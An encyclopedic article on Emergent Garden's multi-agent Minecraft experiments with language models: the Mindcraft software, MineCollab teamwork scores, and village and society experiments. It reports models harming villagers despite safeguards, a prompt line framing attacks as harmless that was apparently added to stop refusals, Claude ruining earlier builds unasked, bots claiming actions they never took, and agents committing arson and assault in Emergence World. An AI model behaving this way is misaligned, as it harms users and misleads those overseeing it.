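# Emergent Garden's multi-agent Minecraft experiments

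## The channel, the Mindcraft software and how bots share a server

Emergent Garden is a YouTube channel on which the programmer Max Robinson publishes videos about artificial life and artificial intelligence. Since 2024 he has set a series of them in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build with cubic blocks. The players in these videos are large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on text and write replies, commands or code. Robinson co-develops Mindcraft, the open-source software that connects the models to the game and can put several of them on one server. He has used it to film models building and destroying villages and a team of Claude models painting a city. He also co-wrote a 2025 paper measuring how well teams of LLMs cook, craft and build in the game.

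An agent is an LLM that runs in a loop, acting, seeing the result and acting again. A bot is a Minecraft character that an agent controls. Minecraft also has villagers, which follow a script built into the game and don't use a language model.

### From artificial life to Andy

Robinson was working on groups of simple things long before he worked on language models. In 2020 he published the code for The Life Engine, a free browser program that simulates evolution on a grid and succeeds a version he started in high school. Its organisms are clusters of coloured cells with jobs such as eating, moving, killing and seeing. An organism that has eaten as much food as it has cells tries to reproduce, and its offspring may carry random changes. Organisms spread if they survive and outbreed their neighbours. Writing as MaxRobinsonTheGreat (2020), in *The Life Engine*, Robinson contrasts this with genetic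 algorithms, where the programmer selects the organisms that do best at some task. Early videos on the channel covered similar subjects. Emergent Garden's *Evolution of Eyes and Brains* (2020) covered organisms that evolve sight and preferences about what to chase or avoid. *Organic neural cellular automata* (2021) showed pixels whose next colour depends only on their neighbours, yet which together form blobs that split like living cells.

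On 17 February 2024 Robinson published the video *Playing Minecraft with ChatGPT*, which introduced Andy, a bot that runs on ChatGPT. Andy mines, crafts, builds and fights in response to a person's messages in the game's chat. In the video's description, Robinson calls Andy "kind of an idiot, but occasionally smart". Andy was the only bot, but commenters were already asking for a hundred or a thousand of them working together.

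The description also credits Kolby Nottingham, the other main developer of Mindcraft. In 2024 he was a doctoral candidate in computer science at the University of California, Irvine, had published research on language-model agents, some of it in Minecraft, and had interned at the games company Latitude (Nottingham, 2024). He and Isadora White of the University of California, San Diego, are joint first authors of the 2025 paper, which Robinson co-authored. It is less clear who wrote which part of the software. The code is hosted under Nottingham's account, and the *mindcraft* README lists Robinson, Nottingham, White and five others as the official development team without specifying who did which work. Robinson has clearly been the software's public face, through demonstrations, updates and an installation tutorial.

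### From a message to an action

Mindcraft builds on Mineflayer, an open-source library that lets a program control a Minecraft character. Earlier research agents often worked at the level of a keyboard and mouse ("jump", "look up") and needed a great deal of special training to do anything useful. Mineflayer has functions for larger steps, such as finding a path to a given place, and a language model that can write code can call them. According to Novita AI, which sells access to language models and publishes a guide to Mindcraft, development of the software began after the paper on Voyager, an earlier Minecraft agent that also worked by writing code.

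A single turn starts when a message or a goal arrives. The message may come from a human player, from another bot or from a file that sets a task. The software then assembles a prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers. In the version that White, Nottingham and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborating Action by Action*, used for their tests, the prompt contains:

- the bot's name, its goal and general instructions on how to behave
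- a short summary of earlier events, which the software renews every 15 steps
- the bot's health, position and inventory
- documentation for the commands
- a few worked examples, and the recent conversation

The model answers in text. If the answer contains a command, the software carries it out in the game, adds the outcome to the bot's history and calls the model again. The outcome is a plain line of text, saying for example that the bot has collected one mushroom or lacks the ingredients for a stew. The cycle repeats until the model writes an answer without a command, and the bot then waits for the next message. The !goal command sets a standing aim and keeps prompting the model to work towards it, so a bot can go on playing with no human in the conversation.

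A bot can therefore say it is doing something without doing it. If its model outputs only "On my way!", the bot doesn't move. The developers evidently ran into this a lot, because the general instructions include a warning against pretending to act, with that phrase as the example of what not to write on its own.

Each bot has a profile, a settings file that names the language model behind it and holds its prompts and examples. Robinson's tutorial, Emergent Garden's *How to Play Minecraft with AI* (2024), treats the profile as a description of both personality and capability. The same file can ask for a "task-focused" character and assign one model to conversation, another to writing code and a third to interpreting images. An embedding model picks the stored worked examples closest to the current conversation and these go into the prompt, so a bot discussing pickaxes gets examples about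 crafting. The embedding model does this by turning text into lists of numbers, which let a program compare meanings.

### Commands, queries and custom code

White and colleagues count 47 ready-made commands in Mindcraft. In their example, a model using Mineflayer alone to give a player four oak logs would have to write code that finds the nearest player named "randy", travels to that player, identifies the oak logs in the bot's inventory and drops four of them. With Mindcraft, the model writes !givePlayer("randy", "oak log", 4), and the software carries out those steps. Other commands collect blocks, follow a recipe, smelt ore, open chests, go to bed or attack. The commands were meant to spare the models low-level syntax problems and bugs, so that a failed task would be evidence about their reasoning or teamwork.

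Some of the commands are queries, which return information without changing the world. A bot doesn't receive continuous updates about its surroundings, so it has to use !nearbyBlocks to check the materials around it, !entities to find nearby players and creatures, and !craftable to see what it could make from its inventory. White and colleagues chose this design to keep the prompt short and free of noise, and they cite earlier research by Nottingham on selecting the facts about a scene that a model needs. The drawback is that when another bot tears down a wall, a bot doesn't know the wall is gone until it queries the spot or someone mentions it.

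Vision has eased this limitation a little. Emergent Garden's *Vision and Vibe Coding* (April 2025) presented commands that let a bot look at a player or a position. White and colleagues had also tried image input. It made no dramatic difference in their initial tests, though they did not evaluate it rigorously.

For anything the 47 commands don't cover, especially free-form building, a bot can issue !newAction with a description of the task. The model then writes JavaScript, the software runs it, and the model receives the output and may try again if the code failed. The more inventive structures in the videos are built this way. Running a language model's code on one's own computer is also a security risk, and Robinson gave it its own chapter in the Andy video. The current release keeps code-writing off by default, and the developers warn users not to join public servers with it on because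 the sandbox around the code is still vulnerable to attack.

Some of a bot's actions come from ordinary program code rather than the language model. Mindcraft's "modes" constantly check the bot's surroundings and react automatically, for instance by avoiding hostile creatures, so a bot that backs away from a monster may not be acting on the model's instructions.

### How bots talk to each other

Bots on the same server share a world, but each runs as its own process and can't access what the others have stored. A bot learns about its teammates' plans only from what they tell it and what it can find out by querying the world.

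Mindcraft's conversation manager handles messages between bots. A bot opens a conversation with !startConversation, naming the other bot and supplying a first message. The message appears in the other bot's prompt, labelled as coming from a bot. The receiving model can reply at once, ignore the message, carry on with another action or speak to a different bot. A bot ends the conversation with !endConversation. Only two bots can be in a conversation at a time, so a team of three or more has to hold a series of two-way conversations.

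The conversation manager also controls the speed of conversations, because language models can exchange messages far faster than a Minecraft character can build. If both bots are busy with an action, the software pauses their conversation until they finish, and if only one is busy, it slows the conversation down. Emergent Garden's *Mindcraft Research Paper!* (2025) shows a simple addition to the game that displays the messages to viewers as speech bubbles above the bots' heads.

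A hypothetical example shows how the two-way rule can leave one bot following an old plan. Suppose three bots, Ash, Birch and Cedar, have agreed to build a shelter beside a river. While Cedar is away cutting wood, Ash runs a query at the site, finds lava and opens a conversation with Birch to propose a nearby hill instead. Birch agrees, and they start building on the hill. Ash's and Birch's histories now include the change of plan, but Cedar's summary still has the river coordinates. When Cedar returns with the wood and queries the blocks by the river, it finds no walls, as it would if building hadn't started, and lays a floor there.

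Cedar doesn't have the news because no bot started a separate conversation with it, and the conversation manager doesn't force any bot to do so. The software hasn't malfunctioned, and each bot has acted sensibly on its own record. Even if Ash sends the news, Cedar's model may ignore it and carry on with the current job, or the detail may be lost the next time the software condenses Cedar's history into a summary. The number of pairs that may need to share news also grows quickly, from one in a team of two bots to three in a team of three and ten in a team of five.

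White and colleagues write that their pairwise system "scales well" to three or more agents. This seems right about the software, which keeps running and can pass messages along a chain of bots, but it is too generous about teamwork, since scores in their own tests fell steeply as teams grew. They also print the log of a real mix-up, similar to the invented one, in which Andy kept asking Jill for sugar cane that Bob had collected.

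### What would count as emergent behaviour

Robinson named the channel after emergence, which he discusses in a video from 22 November 2025, Emergent Garden's *Emergent Complexity* (2025). He defines emergence as what happens when simple things combine into something complex that has properties none of them has alone. His examples include snowflakes, ant colonies and cellular automata, which are grids like The Life Engine in which every cell follows a few fixed rules. In his description of the video, reposted in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Emergent Complexity* (2026), he calls emergence "the most interesting thing in the universe". He advises designers to invent rules and see what follows from them instead of building the end product directly. Designers then have a control problem, which is how to limit unwanted results without stopping the emergence.

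For a group of bots, emergent behaviour is a pattern in the group that no one instructed any single member to produce. Instructions can come from many places, including the goal, the profile, the worked examples and the wording of the command documentation. White and colleagues' bots, for example, received an opening message on joining the world that told them to start a conversation immediately and share resources, so their talking and sharing were not emergent. In one of the cooking runs, four bots had orders to divide the work among themselves and bring all the food to Andy. Sally ended up with the golden apple, Bob with the rabbit stew and Jill with the bread. Only the choice of who cooked what came from the bots' own exchanges.

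The prompt also makes attacking easier. Its documentation for the command that attacks another player includes the reminder that "this is just a game and does not cause real life harm", which the developers presumably added to stop models from refusing to fight. A bot that attacks a neighbour may still have chosen the target and the moment without being told to.

White and colleagues report hints of emergent behaviour in large groups of bots with differing motivations, such as "the formation of societies or cultures". They mention this as a topic for future study and offer no measurements. Somebody also had to write those motivations into the bots. If a person writes one profile for a devout priest and another for a greedy merchant, a server with a church and a market is roughly what that person asked for.

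Language models add a difficulty that The Life Engine doesn't have. Its cells follow rules that Robinson wrote and can list in full, so a surprising pattern must come from their interaction. A language model has been trained on a vast amount of human writing, including stories about villages, leaders and wars, so it could produce a village-like pattern by imitation, with no contribution from the group. One fairly easy check would be to run the same bot alone, with the same profile and goal, and see whether the behaviour still appears. Another would be to delete the suspicious sentence from the prompt and run the group again several times. A pattern that appears only in the group and persists after the deletion is much stronger evidence of emergence than one that merely surprised the person filming it.

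## Measured teamwork in cooking, crafting and construction

MineCollab is a set of tests, built on Mindcraft, that measures how well a team of bots completes a shared job. White and colleagues published it in April 2025 with scores for five language models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o and three versions of Meta's Llama. The researchers concluded that communication between bots was the main obstacle to teamwork. Emergent Garden presented the tests and results in a video on 10 May 2025. All five models are long superseded, so the scores describe what AI could do in 2024 and early 2025.

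### How the tasks force bots to cooperate

Each task gives the bots a common goal and a time limit, and divides something they need among them. Crafting is the simplest case. In an example from the project's instructions, *MineCollab & Running tasks*, two bots have 300 seconds to make pink wool. One starts with pink dye and the other with black wool, so one has to hand over its item before either can craft the pink wool. Harder goals, such as a compass, take several steps. In some runs the software also withholds the crafting plan (a list of ingredients and steps) from one bot, which has to get it from its teammate.

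Cooking takes place on a farm with crops, animals, a furnace, a smoker and a chest of scarcer items. The bots must make a set of dishes and, in the standard version, deliver all of them to one bot. They share supplies, so if there is only enough milk for one cake, they need to agree on who bakes it.

A variant called "Hell's Kitchen" gives each bot the recipe for its teammate's dish. For example, Andy might have to make a cake but have only the baked potato recipe, while Jill has to make the baked potato and has the cake recipe. Andy needs to notice that it lacks the cake recipe and ask Jill for it. Jill then has to pass on every ingredient and step, and Andy has to find and combine the milk, sugar, egg and wheat. Jill needs the same help from Andy with the potato. The software checks each bot's inventory for its own assigned dish, so the run fails unless Andy ends up holding a cake.

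In construction, the bots receive a blueprint that specifies the block for every position in a building. White and colleagues say they divide the materials and tools so that no bot can finish alone. One bot might be able to work only with stone and the other only with wood. The bots can use a command that lists the blocks still missing from a given level and their coordinates. They have ten minutes, or longer if the blueprint has more complicated rooms.

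It is doubtful that construction forces bots to cooperate. In *Multi-agent Framework for Time-Sensitive Complementary Collaboration in Minecraft*, Yi, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the work in each MineCollab task with what the most capable single bot could finish in the time available. They rated cooperation as mandatory in cooking and crafting but not in construction, where they also found no difference between the bots' capabilities or starting items. That conflicts with White and colleagues' description, but the construction log White and colleagues print fits Yi and colleagues' reading better. In it, Jill is carrying stone, terracotta, glass, doors and several colours of carpet, though Andy could have handed some of it over earlier.

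### The scores

A cooking or crafting run scores 1 if the team produces everything required and 0 otherwise, so a model's score is its success rate. A construction run earns partial credit for how closely the building matches the blueprint, so a score of 0.36 roughly means the team got 36% of the blocks right.

| Model | Crafting | Cooking | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
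| GPT-4o | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

White and colleagues' project page gives Llama 3.3 70B a cooking score of 0.63. The digits must be reversed, since the overall average on the same page is consistent only with a score of 0.36.

The small Llama model has 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and could do almost nothing in its original form. White and colleagues then fine-tuned it, training it further to imitate what the 70-billion-parameter Llama had done at each step of a separate set of training tasks. They used only the larger model's successful cooking and crafting runs and the best quarter of its construction runs. The test tasks used different recipes and blueprints, so the small model couldn't pass by repeating a memorised plan.

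After this training, the model beat both GPT-4o and its own teacher at crafting and roughly matched the teacher at construction. The training examples contained both messages and commands, so the gain could have come from better teamwork or from learning to use Mindcraft properly. Learning to use Mindcraft seems likely to account for much of the gain, because a model that starts at zero in crafting and construction is probably failing at the basics.

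### Larger teams

The crafting and cooking scores are averages over teams of two to five bots, but success fell steeply as teams grew. White and colleagues report success rates of up to 90% with two bots and less than 30% with five. They had expected extra bots to help, since bots can work in parallel and adding more doesn't increase any bot's workload. They did not run the closed models on construction with three or more bots because of the cost.

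Part of the decline could come from the scoring, because one missing dish fails the whole run and larger teams tend to get longer orders. In the logs that White and colleagues print, a pair makes two dishes and a team of three makes three. But this can't explain a fall as large as the one they found. If a pair completes a two-dish order 90% of the time and the dishes fail independently, each dish succeeds about 95% of the time. A team with five dishes should then complete its order about 77% of the time.

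Most of the drop therefore seems to come from the bots' effects on each other. White and colleagues mention two bots cooking the same stew, teams losing track of who holds which ingredient, and several bots needing one furnace. This is their best evidence that coordination limits performance. But some of it is physical crowding, which better messages would only partly fix.

### When only a teammate has the recipe

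Performance fell by "as much as 15%" when bots had to communicate detailed plans, according to the paper's abstract, or by "over 15%", according to its introduction. *Blocks, Bots, and Bottlenecks*, a later version for the NeurIPS conference, gives the drop as "up to" 15%. All three figures compare bots that receive the recipe or crafting plan with bots that have to get it from a teammate. The decline in larger teams is a separate result.

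The detailed results support the claim less strongly than the summaries suggest. The table below converts the published percentages into numbers of successful runs. White and colleagues report the number of crafting runs. The cooking percentages for all four models are consistent with 12 runs when every recipe was available and 6 when recipes were withheld from both bots.

| Model | Cooking, recipes given | Cooking, withheld from both | Crafting, full plan | Crafting, partial plan |
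|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 of 12 | 4 of 6 | 12 of 14 | 8 of 11 |
| GPT-4o | 7 of 12 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 14 | 3 of 11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6 of 12 | 2 of 6 | 5 of 14 | 4 of 11 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 5 of 12 | 0 of 6 | 6 of 14 | 5 of 11 |

Success in cooking falls by an average of 14.6 percentage points across the four models, which may be where the 15% comes from. The average fall in crafting is about 4.5 points. GPT-4o did better in cooking without the recipes, and neither Llama model did worse in crafting, although White and colleagues write that withholding the plan hurt every model on both kinds of task.

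These samples are also very small. If withholding the recipes made no difference, chance would still produce a fall at least as large as Claude's, from 11 of 12 to 4 of 6, about one time in four.

Another problem with treating this as a test of communication is that a bot may not need its teammate to tell it the recipe. Minecraft recipes are all over the internet, so a model may know how to make a cake from its training. The software can also reveal ingredients. When a bot in one of the printed cooking logs tries to make mushroom stew without the ingredients, the error message lists what the stew requires. If Hell's Kitchen produced the same message, a bot could learn the ingredients by trying to make the dish and failing.

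### What went wrong in the logs

Several of the printed failures do involve missing information. In one crafting run, Andy has the plan for a campfire and Jill has the coal required. Andy remarks that Jill has coal but never asks for it. Jill, who can't see the plan, decides they must make charcoal, and both go looking for things they don't need. In another run, Jill knows that a compass takes four iron ingots, but Andy doesn't grasp this from Jill's messages and tries to craft it with two. Both runs used Llama 3.3 70B, as did the other crafting failures below.

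Other failures are harder to blame on communication. Two bots were trying to make a bookshelf, which takes six planks and three books, and they had three books between them at the start. Each then called the command for a crafting plan. Andy's plan listed missing raw materials, including sugar cane for paper and rabbit hide for leather, and Andy proposed that Jill search for sugar cane. Andy had told Jill only that it had "some books", so a precise count would have helped. But Andy knew it had two books and Jill had just mentioned having one, so Andy had enough information to work out that they didn't need more.

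In a second bookshelf run, Andy gave Jill two books and immediately tried to craft the bookshelf on its own. When that failed, it tried to get the books back with a command that gives items away, naming itself as the recipient. Andy had lost track of its own plan and misused a command, though nothing had been withheld from it. A pair making a golden carrot had a similar problem when Andy handed over gold nuggets and Jill returned three so that both would have some.

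The failures are most visible in construction. One bot laid a stone floor and its teammates destroyed it, and the same thing happened to a church foundation. White and colleagues observed that bots undid earlier work more often as the job grew longer and there was more to remember. The floor might have survived if the first builder had told its teammates about it, or if they had checked the blueprint before digging.

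### Is communication the main bottleneck?

White and colleagues also tested Llama 3.3 70B on crafting with parts of the system switched off. It succeeded in 36% of runs with everything on and in none with communication off. This confirms that the crafting tasks require bots to communicate, but it doesn't show that poor messages cause most of the failures in normal runs. Removing the summary of earlier events cut success to 12%, and so did removing the worked examples, so memory and knowing how to use the commands evidently matter a great deal too.

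The instructions may also have made the bots worse at communicating. The general prompt tells them to be brief and not to "give instructions or make lists unless asked". A bot that holds the only copy of a recipe needs to do that, and its teammate may not know to ask. White and colleagues did not test the effect of this line. Lee, Sidhu and colleagues later found in *MineCEraft* (2026) that removing the brevity instruction from a Mindcraft bot could substantially change its building results, particularly whether it put up parts in a workable order. Their bot worked alone, so the effect on a team could differ.

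Lee and colleagues also provide the best evidence that a bot working alone can get low building scores because it plans poorly. They gave single Mindcraft bots 723 construction problems written in ordinary language, such as building an arch bridge, and counted a problem as solved only if the result met every pass-or-fail requirement. GPT-5-mini solved 39.6%, Gemini 3 Pro 38.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 26.6%. Two people with graduate degrees in construction engineering solved about 90% of a smaller sample. GPT-5-mini met all the material requirements in 90% of the relevant problems but all the shape requirements in only 38%.

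The models that White and colleagues tested were also weak at spatial planning. GPT-4o scored 41 out of 100 on *MineAnyBuild* (2025), a set of spatial planning tests in Minecraft.

This evidence applies only partly to MineCollab, because Lee and colleagues' bots had to work out a design, while MineCollab's blueprint gives the coordinates of every block. A MineCollab bot has less geometry to solve and is more likely to struggle with completing a long list of placements, reaching the upper floors and remembering what is finished. Claude's construction score stayed in the high thirties on both the simplest and most complicated blueprints, while GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B each lost roughly 7 to 10 points.

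*Gated Coordination for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration in Minecraft Game* (Jian, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested limits on when bots could contact each other. A rerun of Mindcraft's construction tasks with GPT-4o, without these limits, scored 31.1%, almost the same as the original score. Under the limits, a bot with a problem first checked whether it could make or collect the missing item itself, and it sent a short, formatted request only if the problem was important and a teammate was likely to help. The score rose to 35.7%. On new tasks with materials deliberately split between bots, it rose from 21.5% to 32.8%, while the number of messages fell from 78 to 11.

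The original bots talked too much and communicated badly. Jian and colleagues judged that about two-thirds of the requests for help in the standard tasks were unnecessary because the bot could have solved the problem alone. But their system also included ordinary code for crafting or collecting missing items, which probably accounts for some of the gain. Even with all the changes, about two-thirds of the blueprint remained unbuilt.

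White and colleagues are right that coordination hurts larger teams, but they haven't shown that communication is the main bottleneck in all three kinds of task, and in construction it probably isn't. They didn't compare the teams' results with those of a single bot given all the materials, the full blueprint and a proportionally longer time limit. If that bot also completed only a third of the building, messages between bots could hardly be the main cause. This test would be easy to run because Mindcraft already supports tasks for one bot.

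### Newer models

As of December 2025, White and colleagues' leaderboard still listed only the original five models. The 2026 studies don't include directly comparable scores for newer models, because Jian and colleagues kept GPT-4o, and Lee and colleagues tested newer models on different tasks and without teammates. Anyone adding a new model also has to choose the right version of the software, because the developers have changed Mindcraft significantly since the paper and keep a separate copy for exact reproduction.

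The closest test of newer models in teams comes from Yi and colleagues, who ran GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 on tasks they designed. They compared teams in which one bot plans for everyone with teams whose bots negotiate as equals. They modelled the negotiating teams on MineCollab but let each bot message several others at once. With the game paused while the models generated their responses, GPT-5.1 teams preparing a shelter for an approaching flood or avalanche succeeded 42% of the time with a central planner and 24% with negotiation. When fighting a boss monster, they did better with negotiation, at 40% against 28%.

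When the game ran continuously, none of these teams succeeded more than 15% of the time, largely because each call to a model took around 20 seconds. Adding bots raised the success rate in fighting and in mining blocks that soon vanish, where each extra bot adds damage or digging. Larger teams tended to do worse in the shelter task, which required a bigger shelter for a bigger team and succeeded only if every bot survived.

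## Villages, destruction and rivalry in the Minecraft videos

MineCollab gives bots a fixed goal and scores the result, whereas in his videos Robinson mostly leaves the design to the models and judges what they build by eye. In Emergent Garden's *Good and Evil AI in Minecraft* (2 February 2025), he has the models build large showpieces, then build a village meant to benefit its villagers, and then make villagers suffer. The models include Claude 3.5, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek.

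It isn't clear how many bots Robinson had on the server at once, or whether they messaged each other. One bot alone could probably have done everything the video covers, so the video is weak evidence about groups of bots.

### Cathedrals and slop

Early in the video, bots build large structures from a person's description in ordinary language. The model writes JavaScript and Minecraft console commands, which are instructions typed directly to the game. A single command can fill a large space with stone, without the bot having to mine or carry anything. This lets a bot build a cathedral, while the teams in MineCollab ran out of time on much smaller buildings.

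The models also produced a lot of "slop", meaning low-quality AI output in bulk. Claude produced the worst of it, and the mediocre structures it kept adding to the impressive ones gradually ruined the earlier work.

Mindcraft bots rely on queries, which probably made this worse. A fill command normally replaces whatever is in the space, so a model that picks coordinates for a new tower without checking can put a wall through an older building, and the command will still succeed.

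The damage resembles the dug-up floors in MineCollab, but a single model can also clutter its own site if it receives one building request after another with no instruction to preserve anything. So the damage was unplanned, but it probably wasn't emergent behaviour.

Robinson then asked for houses and villages that would meet a Minecraft player's practical needs. This was a harder test because a house needs a door at ground level, stairs that reach the next floor and enough light to stop monsters from appearing indoors, while a cathedral can be solid stone inside and still look splendid from outside. The models that had built spectacular cathedrals showed the limits of their understanding on this task. Shape was also the weak point in Lee and colleagues' later tests of single bots.

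### A village for the villagers, and then against them

For the "villager utopia" experiment, Robinson gave the models a starter village and asked them to benefit its villagers as much as possible. He told them to expand and improve the village and spawn new villagers. He treated this as a small test of alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want.

The villagers are scripted characters. They look for beds, take up a trade if they find the right workstation, and breed when they have food and spare beds. They can't ask the language models for a building or object to one, so models planning a settlement for them are far from a society of agents.

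Success is also hard to define, because "benefit the villagers" leaves a lot for the model to interpret. A count of villagers would be a poor measure, since the models had instructions to spawn more of them. It would be better to count how many villagers survive several nights, can reach a bed and have a job. But a model could score well by packing the villagers into a windowless hall with rows of beds and workstations, which few viewers would call a utopia.

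Robinson then asked the same models to make the villagers suffer as much as possible. The models complied despite their safeguards, and were as inventive about harm as they had been about the utopia.

How worrying this is depends on what the models thought they were doing. Human players often trap and kill villagers, and no person gets hurt, so a model's willingness to do the same in a game is only weak evidence about what it would do if the victims were real. The result is still evidence against the idea that the utopia showed the models cared about villagers, since they turned against the villagers as soon as the request changed.

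### Harm that nobody requested

Towards the end of the video, Robinson describes AI as one of many powerful technologies whose effects depend on how people use them. He cites the computer scientist Yann LeCun and the wider debate about AI safety. His experiment fits this view well because the same models built things to help or harm the villagers, depending on what he asked for.

The comparison with other technologies works less well for agents, because an agent keeps choosing new actions after the user stops giving instructions. It can do harm the user neither requested nor wanted. In a mild example from Robinson's own video, Claude ruined the earlier buildings, though presumably nobody asked it to.

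Emergence World, a May 2026 test with ten agents per world and 15-day runs, had much more serious results. Agents left to run on their own committed arson and assault and voted to delete themselves, according to Improve the News' *AI Agents Commit Arson, Crimes in Virtual World Test*. The site presents competing interpretations, the most critical being that instructions in a prompt are not enough to keep autonomous agents under control.

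Robinson could answer that the outcome still depends on people, because they decide where to run an agent and what it can touch. This is true, but then "use" covers much more than good or bad intentions. A user who only wants a nice village also has to protect existing buildings, check on the bot and keep a backup of the world, and outside a game there may be no backup.

### Models side by side, and models against each other

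Of these videos, Robinson's *Vision and Vibe Coding*, from 5 April 2025, comes closest to showing rivalry between models. Emergent Garden gave Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5, GPT-4.5 and versions of DeepSeek building tasks such as pixel art and statues of creepers, the green monsters that explode near players. The models could use new vision commands to inspect what they had built and try to correct it. They also did "vibe coding", in which a person loosely describes a program and the model writes the code. Here the code moved blocks to make animations, simulations and small games.

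In these comparisons, one model's statue could look better than another's, but neither model gained anything by blocking the other or taking its materials. Neither this video nor *Good and Evil AI in Minecraft* appears to show bots trading, fighting or running a settlement together.

Robinson's comparisons were informal and are useful mainly for seeing what kind of thing each model builds. Ranking the models would require several attempts at each prompt, because the same model can build a good statue once and a poor one the next time. It would also require judges who don't know which model built what. Robinson pointed viewers to more formal work, including a separate Minecraft benchmark and the Mindcraft paper, which came out later that month.

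*PillagerBench* (2025), a later benchmark by other researchers, pits teams of language-model agents against opposing teams in Minecraft. Its two scenarios, Mushroom War and Dash & Dine, require agents to cooperate with teammates while competing with opponents for limited resources. The game keeps running while the models generate their responses, so a good plan can arrive too late. The benchmark includes built-in opponents, so researchers can test different models against the same rival.

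In October 2026 the start-up investor Y Combinator and Olam Labs, which builds environments for groups of agents, published a series of experiments called *Agents in Games*. They connected models to Minecraft with their own software, which they say was partly inspired by Mindcraft. In one experiment, ten GPT-6.1 Sol agents played against ten Claude Opus 5.5 agents in Bed Wars, a game mode in which each team defends a bed and tries to destroy the other team's.

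The GPT team attacked more and used more complicated tactics, while the Claude team mostly defended, according to the Chinese news report *50个AI代理在《我的世界》建文明* (快科技, 2026). At one point a faulty tool stopped the agents from breaking blocks. GPT agents worked out what was wrong and sent their teammates a workaround, while some of the Claude agents concluded that the blocks were unbreakable and gave up.

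The experimenters also ran seven matches of Mindustry, a factory-building and strategy game, with 50 agents on each side. GPT won six. The experimenters described the GPT agents as a swarm that split work into small pieces and exchanged messages constantly, and the Claude agents as a group with one dominant leader that reached agreement fairly democratically. They thought the swarm was better suited to a fast game, which may be right, but seven matches is a small sample. Two equally strong sides would produce a result at least this lopsided about one time in eight. The models could also differ in speed or knowledge of the game, which would affect the score however the agents worked together.

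### Do groups of bots form societies?

In a comment on *Playing Minecraft with ChatGPT*, one of the viewers who wanted a thousand Andys already imagined "stumbling upon a civilization of AI bots". White and colleagues hinted at bot societies but gave no measurements. Other groups have tried the experiment on a larger scale, and in each case it matters how much of the society came from people rather than the bots.

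The best-known case is Project Sid, which the start-up Altera ran in Minecraft in 2024 with up to 1,000 agents. Science Focus' *1,000 AIs were left to build their own village* reports that the agents farmed, opened markets and used emeralds as currency, and that some became leaders or priests or bribed their peers for influence. The agents also worked together to light paths home for missing members. OODA Loop's *These AI Minecraft characters did weirdly human stuff all on their own* reports that they voted on tax reforms and took up specialist jobs after "just a nudge through text prompting".

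The setup explains much of the agents' behavior. Altera's researchers introduced the religion by making a small group of agents its priests, and they wrote the tax law that the agents then voted on. The agents didn't have to invent a currency, because Minecraft's scripted villagers already trade in emeralds.

The researchers didn't decide which agents would convert, and the specialist jobs seem to have developed without anyone assigning them. In one episode, a farmer wanted to leave for adventures, and the others persuaded it to stay and keep feeding the group. If nobody wrote that conflict into the agents' instructions, it is better evidence of social behaviour than the existence of a church.

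Emergence World had far fewer agents in each world but ran for much longer. The arson could happen without anyone requesting it, but only because people had built a world in which agents could set fires. The agents also needed starting instructions, and an agent given a grudge or a dramatic life story would be more likely to commit a crime. In a world of ten agents, one like that could change how all the others behave. The crimes would be better evidence of emergence if they recurred in repeated runs with neutral starting instructions.

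In Y Combinator's largest Minecraft experiment, the organisers put 50 GPT-6.1 Sol agents in a survival world for three hours with the goal "Build a thriving civilization". The agents had a directory of everyone's names, a shared computer for files and private messaging. The organisers published the goal and many of the agents' files, which makes it easier to see what people supplied.

Within 90 seconds the agents had cut down almost every tree within reach of the starting point. An agent called Ada became the leader. It wrote a plan for the settlement, and the others asked for Ada's approval before acting. The first night went badly, and 22 of the run's 34 deaths came in the first 20 minutes. An agent that died came back to life and lost only the items it was carrying, but the group still became much more cautious and crowded into shelters on later nights. Ada eventually told the others to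 "idle in lit closed shelters until assigned short productive tasks".

Food was short, and the agents developed a bureaucracy to manage it. An agent called Ines kept a written queue of hungry agents and approved requests individually, including one for a single cooked cod. The group also had permits, written rules and appointed operators for particular jobs. 快科技 reports that four agents spent 11 minutes deciding who should be in charge of fertilising one wheat field. The group sent about 5,900 messages but never built a thriving civilisation.

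The ration queues and permits are fairly good evidence of emergent behaviour, because nobody asked for them and a bot living alone would have no use for them. They are better evidence than anything in Robinson's village experiments. But the organisers' choices still shaped the behaviour. Ada became leader because its name came first in the directory, so a shuffled list might well have produced a different leader. The word "civilization" may also have prompted the models to imitate governments described in their training data. Running the group again with the goal "stay alive" would show how much of the bureaucracy came from the word "civilization".

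A team with a narrower goal organised itself quite differently. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) told four agents to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss, without assigning roles or a plan. The agents had in-game chat and a shared memory, and controlled their characters through Mineflayer, the library that Mindcraft also uses. They won after 27 hours and 14 minutes, having written 2,783 programs and died 605 times. They divided up the work, shared what they learned and recovered each other's lost items. One agent focused on tools and finding the fortress and stronghold, while another handled supplies and destroyed six of the ten crystals that heal the dragon.

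The four agents sent only 229 chat messages between them, about two per agent per hour. The 50 agents in the civilisation experiment averaged nearly 40. The Gemini agents could also pass on information through their shared memory, so the real gap in communication is smaller. They still developed a working division of labour with very little discussion and nothing resembling a government. This was a single run on the game's Easy setting, so it doesn't show how reliably such a team would organise itself.

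## Claude agents painting one city, and Robinson's view of agent teams

In *The Chaos of AI Agents*, an Emergent Garden video released on 26 July 2025, Robinson examines what a team of agents can achieve outside Minecraft. Several Claude agents try to make one large picture of a city. As with a team of Mindcraft bots, any agent can change or ruin what the others have made. Robinson uses their performance to question a well-known prediction about AI.

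### Several agents and one image

The video is about command-line agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI. A person types a request, and the agent runs commands on the computer, edits files, installs software and executes code. A single agent can make art without anyone directing each step. It writes a Python script that draws an image, looks at the result, changes the script and runs it again.

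For the city painting, Robinson ran each Claude agent as a separate process. The agents communicated through shared files, including one called plan.txt, and through the unfinished picture. They struggled with the painting and with more open-ended exploration.

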